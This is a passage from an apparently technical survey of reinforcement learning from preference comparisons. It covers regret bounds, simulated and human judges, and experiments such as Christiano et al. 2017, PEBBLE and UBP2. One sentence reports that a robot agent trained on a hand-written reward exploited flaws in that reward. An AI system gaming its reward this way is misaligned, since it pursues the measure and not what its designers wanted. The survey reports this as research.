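If one utility is the right target and the people who answer only sometimes depart from it, much stronger guarantees are possible. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* studies $M$ sources that all judge the same pair of trajectories in each of $K$ episodes. In every episode, a source's probability of preferring the learner's trajectory may differ from the ideal one. These differences may add up to at most ω over all episodes. If the transitions are known, regret is of order

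$$\sqrt{K/M}+\omega,$$

apart from factors for the number of features, and no algorithm can do much better. With 10,000 episodes, the first term is 100 for one source and 20 for 25 sources. Beyond that point, additional sources help little if ω is much above 20.

The second term is unavoidable because errors can hide the information the learner needs. Suppose one of two actions has a probability of winning that is $\omega/K$ higher than the other's, but every source answers as if the two were equal. The answers are wrong only when the learner tries the better action, so the errors add up to at most $\omega$. The learner cannot tell the actions apart, so on average it loses about $\omega/2$.

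Ignoring the errors can be much worse. In one case constructed in the paper, a learner that pools all answers and treats them as unbiased has regret of order $\omega\sqrt K$. With ω = 10 and 10,000 episodes, the part of the regret caused by errors is 1,000 instead of 10. The bias enters the pooled estimate, the learner is too confident in that estimate, and optimism then leads it to repeat the same mistake. The proposed algorithm gives less weight to answers about comparisons that are still very uncertain, because a wrong answer can do the most damage there.

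The budget suits occasional mistakes better than lasting disagreement. If a source's probabilities are off by 5 percentage points in every episode, ω grows in proportion to $K$ and reaches 500 after 10,000 episodes, so the bound no longer guarantees that the average loss vanishes. Ana, Ben and Carla would exceed any useful budget. The learner also needs an upper limit on ω in advance, and the guarantee fails if that limit is too low. When the transitions are unknown, the bound has a further term that doesn't shrink with more sources, because 25 people watching the same episode provide no more data about how often the robot slips than one person would.

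This bound limits regret in win probabilities against a fixed reference policy, so, like the earlier bounds on win probabilities, it guarantees little about returns.

### Preferences that change between episodes

Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2026), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, put no limit on how much preferences change from one episode to the next. Their example is a website that shows a user two items and observes which one they click, thereby influencing what they want to see next. In each state, the learner picks a pair of options and sees one comparison. The preferences may contain cycles, but they must not react to what the learner does. An option's score in a state is its Borda count, and regret compares the learner with the best single policy in hindsight.

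For $T$ episodes, $K$ options and known transitions, the lowest achievable regret is of order

$$(H^3SK)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3},$$

up to logarithms, once $T$ is large enough. Halving the average loss therefore takes eight times as many episodes, compared with four when regret grows with $\sqrt T$.

The rate is slower because, to estimate the Borda count, the learner has to compare options with random opponents, including bad ones, and showing bad options adds regret. Suppose it does this in a fraction ρ of its decisions. The regret from these comparisons grows with $\rho T$, while the regret from inaccurate estimates grows with $\sqrt{T/\rho}$. Both are $T^{2/3}$ when ρ is $T^{-1/3}$. Tsuchiya and colleagues also show that regret is larger by a factor of $H^{1/3}$ than it would be if the displayed pair had no influence on the next state. In the hardest cases, the informative comparisons lead the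 learner into bad states for the rest of the episode.

With 10 steps, 100 states and 10 options, the formula gives $100\,T^{2/3}$. The largest possible loss is 10 per episode, so the bound is uninformative for the first 1,000 episodes, and it guarantees an average loss of at most 1 per episode only after a million. Even with no loss, the learner would only match the best policy that never changes. If users want news in half of the episodes and music in the other half, and the state doesn't indicate which, the best such policy may be to always show news, which disappoints users half the time.

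## How preference-based agents compare with agents given the true reward

Most of the bounds in the earlier sections are too loose to predict how a learner performs on an actual task, so researchers also run experiments. They usually take a task with a known reward, hide the reward from the agent, and have a program report which trajectory earned more. If they also train a second agent on the reward itself, the gap between the two scores shows how much the first agent lost by learning from comparisons. Many papers leave out this second agent and compare preference-based methods only with each other.

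### Three small environments

Novoseller and colleagues tested Dueling Posterior Sampling, which estimates a reward for every state-action pair and plans with random draws around its estimates, in three simulated environments. The first was RiverSwim, a chain of six states with two actions. The agent must keep choosing one action to reach a large reward, while always choosing the other earns a small reward that is much easier to find. The second was a set of randomly generated environments with 10 states and 5 actions. The third was Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They divided the car's position and velocity into 10 levels each, and an episode ended when the car reached the top of the hill or after 500 steps.

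Dueling Posterior Sampling was compared with ordinary posterior sampling, which explores in the same way but receives the true reward at every step. Two long Mountain Car episodes give the reward-based agent 1,000 numbers, while the preference-based agent gets one bit. Over 100 runs of each algorithm, Dueling Posterior Sampling was still competitive with ordinary posterior sampling, and it clearly beat an earlier preference-based method that explores by sometimes acting at random. The experiments tested three ways of turning preferences into rewards. Versions based on Gaussian processes, a more flexible statistical model, often did better than the linear regression that the regret analysis covers.

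Mountain Car is an easier test of learning from comparisons than it looks, because its reward is −1 at every step until the car reaches the top. An agent that assigned the same negative number to every state and action would have the reward exactly right, so it only has to learn from the answers that shorter episodes are better. The random environments are harder because they have 50 different rewards to estimate.

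In each environment, four simulated judges followed the logistic link, each at a different temperature. In Mountain Car, the temperatures ranged from 0.001 to 100. The judge at a temperature of 10 prefers a run that is 10 steps shorter in 73 per cent of comparisons, and the judge at 100 prefers it in only 52 per cent. A fifth judge followed a linear link and was even noisier.

In RiverSwim, most versions of the algorithm did best at a temperature of 1, not at 0.001, where the judge almost never errs. Novoseller and colleagues explain that error-free answers make it harder to escape the small reward. Suppose the easy action earns 0.2 per episode, a failed attempt to reach the large reward earns 0, and a successful one earns 5. Early on, nearly all attempts fail. An error-free judge always prefers the easy trajectory to a failed attempt, so each such answer pushes the agent towards the easy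 action.

At a temperature of 1, the judge prefers the easy trajectory to a failed attempt in only 55 per cent of comparisons. The agent therefore has little evidence for the easy action and keeps trying the other action. Once an attempt succeeds, the judge prefers it to the easy trajectory in 99 per cent of comparisons. The error rates thus show that the first difference is small and the second is large. Too much noise hides both differences. At a temperature of 10, for example, the judge would prefer the successful attempt to the easy trajectory in only 62 per cent of comparisons.

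### A later test with a different winner

Xu and colleagues compared Dueling Posterior Sampling with their own policy search, which finds the better action in each state through duels and never estimates a reward. One task was a 4 × 4 grid in which the agent moves right or down from one corner to the opposite corner. Three randomly chosen squares each held a reward of 1/3, and the best possible total was 2/3. The other task used random environments with 20 states and five steps. Every method got between two and eight episodes per state, and the researchers then evaluated the resulting policy.

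The policy search won on both tasks, averaged over 32 runs, and led by more than two standard deviations in the random environments. Xu and colleagues used the version of Dueling Posterior Sampling that did best in its original tests. With nearly error-free answers, the policy search almost always found the optimal route on the grid. At a temperature of 1, results on the grid varied widely for all methods, which is unsurprising because a route with one more reward then wins only 58 per cent of its comparisons.

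Xu and colleagues suggest that Dueling Posterior Sampling explores almost at random until its estimates are good, while their own method deliberately travels to each state. They also measured only the final policy after a small budget of episodes, whereas Novoseller and colleagues had measured how much reward the agent collected while learning, which Dueling Posterior Sampling aims to maximise. No agent in Xu and colleagues' test was given the true reward, so the results don't show how much either method lost by learning from comparisons. The grid also has only 20 possible routes, fewer than the smallest budget of episodes.

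### From tables of states to neural networks

Neither algorithm could handle a task with too many states to list. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used people's comparisons to train three neural networks to predict reward, while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent on the predicted reward. People watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds and could prefer one clip, call the two equal, or say that they couldn't compare them. They mostly saw pairs on which the networks disagreed.

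The study compared agents trained with the same kind of learning algorithm on answers from people, answers from an error-free simulated judge, or the true reward. Most of the people were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took three to five seconds per answer on average.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 answers to preference comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, although their training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated answers, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were clearly better.

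These are far fewer answers than the bound for Xu and colleagues' policy search, which came to about 100,000 comparisons for an environment with just 20 states. But that bound has to cover the hardest possible environment, and the policy search learns each state separately, whereas a neural network can apply what it learns from one clip to similar positions and movements.

The seven Atari games were harder. People answered 5,500 questions per game, which took about five hours. At the US minimum wage, that time would have cost about $36, compared with about $25 for computing.

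| Game | Simulated answers, compared with the true reward | Notable result with human answers |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close, even with 3,300 answers | – |
| Seaquest | Eventually close, but slower | – |
| Q\*bert | Eventually close, but slower | Never got past the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Improved a lot, but never equal | – |
| Enduro | Little progress with either | Better than the true reward |

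On most games, agents trained on 5,500 human answers did about as well as agents trained on 5,500 simulated answers, or slightly worse. They often did about as well as agents trained on 3,300 simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human answers were less effective because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other and worked at uneven rates, which left too many answers about the same stage of training. In Q\*bert, the short clips may also have been hard to understand.

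The results from human feedback are less certain than the others. Each comes from a single training run, while the other curves average three or five runs. For two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers gave the feedback because of time constraints.

The timing of the questions also affected what the agent learned. When the researchers collected all answers at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played very long rallies. The reward network was trained only on early behaviour and captured only part of the reward.

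### Fewer questions and faulty judges

The algorithms in the 2017 study learned only from recent experience. Older experience carried rewards from an outdated version of the reward network, which could mislead the agent. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) kept all of the agent's experience and recalculated the reward of every stored step whenever the network changed, so the agent could reuse its experience many times.

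They also changed what people see first. An untrained agent moves at random, and its clips are hard to tell apart. Before anybody answers a question, PEBBLE therefore lets the agent explore with an artificial reward,

$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\log\|s-s^{k}\|,$$

where $s^k$ is the $k$-th closest state among those it has already visited. The agent earns more for reaching unfamiliar states, so the first clips show more varied behaviour.

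Lee and colleagues report better results than earlier preference-based methods on simulated walking and robot arm tasks. They also compared an agent taught by people in real time with one trained on a hand-written reward. The agent taught by people behaved more as intended, while the other exploited flaws in its reward, which did not capture what people wanted. Benchmarks that score both agents with the hand-written reward would miss this advantage of learning from comparisons.

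Later in 2021, the same three researchers and Anca Dragan published B-Pref, a set of tests with deliberately faulty simulated judges. It rates preference-based agents relative to agents trained on the true reward. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe four ways in which its judges can depart from perfect answers:

- They choose at random according to the logistic link, at an adjustable temperature.
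- They reverse a fixed share of their answers.
- They are short-sighted and give more weight to the end of a clip. With a discount of 0.9, for example, a reward ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as one at the end.
- They skip a pair if the clips contain too little reward.

According to Abdelkareem and colleagues, both the 2017 method and PEBBLE did well only when the judge made no errors, and they did much worse as the answers became more random. Reversed answers are especially damaging under the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward network scores one clip 10 points higher than another, one reversed answer about that pair adds 10 to its loss, as much as 14 answers would add if it predicted them no better than a coin toss. To fit the reversed answer, the network has to shrink a difference that may be correct.

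Christiano and colleagues limited this damage by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, so the reversed answer adds only 3 to the loss. But the same kind of assumption didn't improve predictions of people's choices in the delivery study. Reversed answers also don't help as noise did in RiverSwim, because the judge reverses answers about large and small differences equally often.

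### Learning from segments without a reward model

Recent work has made preference-based methods more capable, but often without a reward-based agent for comparison. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, published in August, train a policy from comparisons of segments without fitting a reward model. In each round, their algorithm

1. runs the current policy for ten episodes and cuts the trajectories into segments of equal length,
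2. forms random pairs of segments and asks for the same comparison 50 times,
3. inverts the logistic link to turn the share of answers into a difference in return, and
4. makes the actions in the better segment more likely, in proportion to this difference, while limiting how far the policy can move.

In this model, the judge adds the rewards in a segment to the rewards expected afterwards if the current policy continues. This sum resembles Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return, but its estimate of future rewards is for the current policy. The judge needs less knowledge than in the regret preference model.

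Assmus and colleagues prove that the best segment length is a compromise. If the judge's estimates of the future are wrong by up to $\nu$, and the judge sees $N$ steps per round in segments of length $L$, the error in a policy's estimated value is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Bigl(\frac{L}{N}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\Bigr)^{1/2}+\nu\,\gamma^{L-1}.$$

Longer segments make the second term smaller because they leave less to guess, but they increase the first term because there are fewer segments to average over. In simulations with 4,000 runs per setting, the best segment length increased with the number of steps shown, as the formula predicts.

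In their main experiment, Assmus and colleagues tested their method on three simulated robots, with 100 runs per setting, against three other methods that also learn without a reward model but compare whole trajectories. As episodes got longer, their method's average reward per step stayed the same or improved, while most of the other methods stagnated or got worse. With the longest episodes, at least one of the method's three segment lengths beat every other method on every robot. No agent received the true reward, so the experiment doesn't show how close the method came to reward-based learning.

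The researchers gave all methods that compare ready-made pairs the same number of steps to show, but not the same number of answers. With 1,000-step episodes, two of the rival methods compared 45 pairs of trajectories per round. The same number of steps makes 900 pairs of 50-step segments, so the new method received 20 times as many answers. The new method also gets more answers as episodes get longer, while those two rivals get a fixed number, which probably explains part of its growing lead.

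With 50 answers per pair and 100 rounds, those segments require 4.5 million answers, which would take 5,000 hours at four seconds each. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain, and suggest using AI systems or fixed rules as judges.

The experiments also made the judge of whole trajectories less sensitive as episodes got longer. The temperature was $H/10$ for an episode of $H$ steps, so an average advantage of 0.1 per step gave the better trajectory a 73 per cent chance of winning at any episode length. This keeps the comparisons on the steep part of the link function, but a real person might not adjust for length like this.

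In a second experiment, the method trained a language model to produce less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier providing the feedback. For continuations of up to 64 tokens (short pieces of text), it performed about as well as one of the two methods it was compared with and better than the other. With longer continuations, it learned faster, while the other two methods learned more slowly.

### Planning where the models are uncertain

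*UBP2*, from June 2026, uses planning to reduce the number of questions. The agent learns several models of the environment, several of the reward and several of the long-term value of actions. It simulates many possible futures, picks the one with the highest total of predicted return and a bonus for uncertainty, and carries out that future's first action. It also asks about segments that look good but whose rewards are uncertain. Once it has used all its questions, it stops planning and follows a learned policy.

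The next table shows results for seven of the ten robot-arm tasks, with the number of simulated answers for each. The success rates are averages over all of training, so both fast learning and a good final policy raise them. RUNE and MRN are preference-based methods from 2022 that do not plan.

| Task | Answers | UBP2 | Planning without uncertainty | RUNE | MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a door | 500 | 97.8% | 95.6% | 91.5% | 94.2% |
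| Close a window | 500 | 93.1% | 74.7% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| Press a coffee machine's button | 1,000 | 86.2% | 75.3% | 90.4% | 87.7% |
| Open a door | 2,000 | 70.7% | 61.5% | 41.7% | 48.2% |
| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 77.7% | 43.7% | 35.9% | 38.1% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 5,000 | 36.4% | 1.1% | 35.5% | 28.3% |
| Use a hammer | 10,000 | 29.9% | 14.8% | 4.6% | 7.5% |
| Average of all ten tasks | – | 76.1% | 62.6% | 60.8% | 61.6% |

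Planning alone barely improved on the older methods, so most of the gain came from using uncertainty. Using it to choose the questions mattered more than adding a bonus for an uncertain reward. The average fell to 69.3 per cent when the questions were not chosen this way, and to 75.5 per cent when the bonus was removed. The advantage may not extend to every kind of task, since the methods without planning did better at making a simulated cheetah run when the agents had to learn from camera images.

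None of these agents received the true reward, so we cannot tell whether the low success rate with the hammer comes from learning from preferences or from the difficulty of the task. Testing an agent with the same planner and the true reward would distinguish between these explanations.

### When the simulated judge follows the learner's model

Simulated answers are easy to collect and repeat, but they usually come from the kind of judge that the learner assumes. The match is closest in Assmus and colleagues' robot experiment. Their learner assumes that the judge considers future rewards and answers according to a logistic link, and the simulated judge does both. It estimates future rewards from what happened later in the same episode, which a person watching a short clip wouldn't know. The 50 answers to each question are also independent, but a real person's answers probably wouldn't be.

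Other experiments include some mismatch between the judge and the learner's assumptions. Novoseller and colleagues' regression assumes a linear link, but it did well with answers from a logistic one. Christiano and colleagues' learner allowed for errors, but its simulated judge made none. In both cases, the judge still added up the rewards in each clip or trajectory, as the learner assumed. The subjects of the delivery study also considered where a segment led. An experiment in which the judge only adds up rewards cannot show how much this would harm learning.

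The 2017 results roughly show how much simulated answers overstate a method's performance, since the same system learned from both simulated and human answers. On the robot tasks, human answers were sometimes only half as efficient as simulated ones. But the contractors who gave them had read a description of the agent's goal, so even with human answers, the experiments mostly tested how people apply a goal they are given.

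Comparisons are most useful for tasks that have no reward function, but these tasks also have no reward-trained agent to compare against. Christiano and colleagues taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. They made the comparisons themselves and judged the result by watching it. This shows that the method can teach a new behaviour, but not how close the robot came to the best possible backflip.

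### Tasks that need no reward

Sometimes an agent does well because the task hardly requires a reward. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) found that on many standard benchmarks for learning from stored data, an agent still learned a good policy when trained with a trivial reward, such as the same number for every step.

An offline agent trained on comparisons can score almost as well as one trained on the true reward even when the comparisons have taught it little, because offline algorithms usually stay close to the behaviour in the dataset. Suppose a robot reaches its dock in 95 per cent of the stored episodes. An agent that copies the data will dock about 95 per cent of the time without any reward. If an agent trained on comparisons docks 96 per cent of the time and one trained on the true reward 97, the two look almost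 equal, but the comparisons have added only one percentage point over copying. Researchers can detect this problem by also training an agent on a constant reward.

A similar problem arises when an agent collects its own data and its episodes end at informative moments. If an episode ends whenever a walking robot falls, any constant positive reward teaches the robot to stay upright. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings from their robot tasks and replaced them with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. In the Atari games, they also hid the ends of lives and episodes from the agents. Their agents therefore had to rely on the answers for information that these endings reveal in other benchmarks.

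### When comparisons beat the true reward

Agents trained on 1,400 simulated answers did slightly better than agents given the true reward. This advantage must come from how the learning algorithm uses the information, because the answers contained no information that the true reward didn't. The simulated judge computed every answer from the true reward, and an agent that sees the reward could produce the same answers by adding it up over each clip and comparing the totals.

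Christiano and colleagues suspect that the learned reward was better *shaped* than the true reward, meaning that it gave the agent useful feedback earlier. The reward network tends to give positive rewards to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. An agent trained on the true reward has to learn for itself that this behaviour leads to a high reward. A fairer comparison would use an agent trained on a well-shaped version of the true reward.

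Human comparisons can add information beyond the true reward. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, so it rarely sees the reward for doing so. People tended to prefer clips in which the agent made progress towards overtaking, and the agent learned from this. It performed better than an agent trained on the true reward with the same kind of algorithm. However, it only about matched DQN, another algorithm trained on the true reward, so the comparisons had made up for a weakness in the first algorithm's exploration.

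In the Ant task, the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The true reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but it helped less. In both tasks, people gave the agent hints about how to reach the goal. This fits Knox and colleagues' argument that a network trained on people's choices may learn an action's advantage instead of its reward, and that an agent can learn faster from the advantage.

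A numerical reward may also be the wrong target. Abdelkareem and colleagues report that in text summarisation, learning from preferences matched human judgements of quality better than learning from automatic scores such as ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary. This is a good reason to use comparisons, but it does not show that they would beat a reward that accurately measured quality.

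### Comparisons against numerical ratings

People could score each clip instead of comparing two. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for the robots and the new behaviours. Lee and colleagues likewise argue that methods based on numerical feedback have been hard to scale because people can't reliably assign a value to a behaviour.

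The 2017 study also used a simulated judge to compare two reward networks, one trained on comparisons and the other on the exact total reward of each clip. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better. In the Atari games, where the researchers reduced every reward to little more than its sign, neither was consistently better.

Subtracting one clip's exact total from another's shows which clip is better and by how much, so it seems odd that a learner would do worse with exact totals than with comparisons. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the varying size of the rewards made the totals hard to fit. Under squared error, a miss of 10 counts 100 times as much as a miss of 1, so training mainly reduces errors on the clips with the largest totals. Comparisons avoid this problem, but a different way of fitting the totals might avoid it too.

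Exact totals also lack the main weakness of human ratings, which is that a person's standards can change. Suppose a rater gives a clip 7 out of 10 in the morning and, after watching many better ones, gives an equally good clip 5 in the afternoon. A learner would conclude that the clips differ by 2 points. If the rater compares them side by side, the stricter standard lowers both equally and doesn't change the difference between them.

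A rating on a five-point scale can convey up to 2.3 bits, compared with one bit for a choice between two clips, and it requires watching only one clip. A fair test would therefore give the people rating clips and the people comparing them the same amount of time, not the same number of questions.

Abdelkareem and colleagues describe a method that lets people grade how strongly they prefer a clip, using any number between 0 and 1. It performed better than the 2017 system and needed fewer questions. But it also used a second network to predict people's answers, so the improvement cannot be credited to the graded answers alone.
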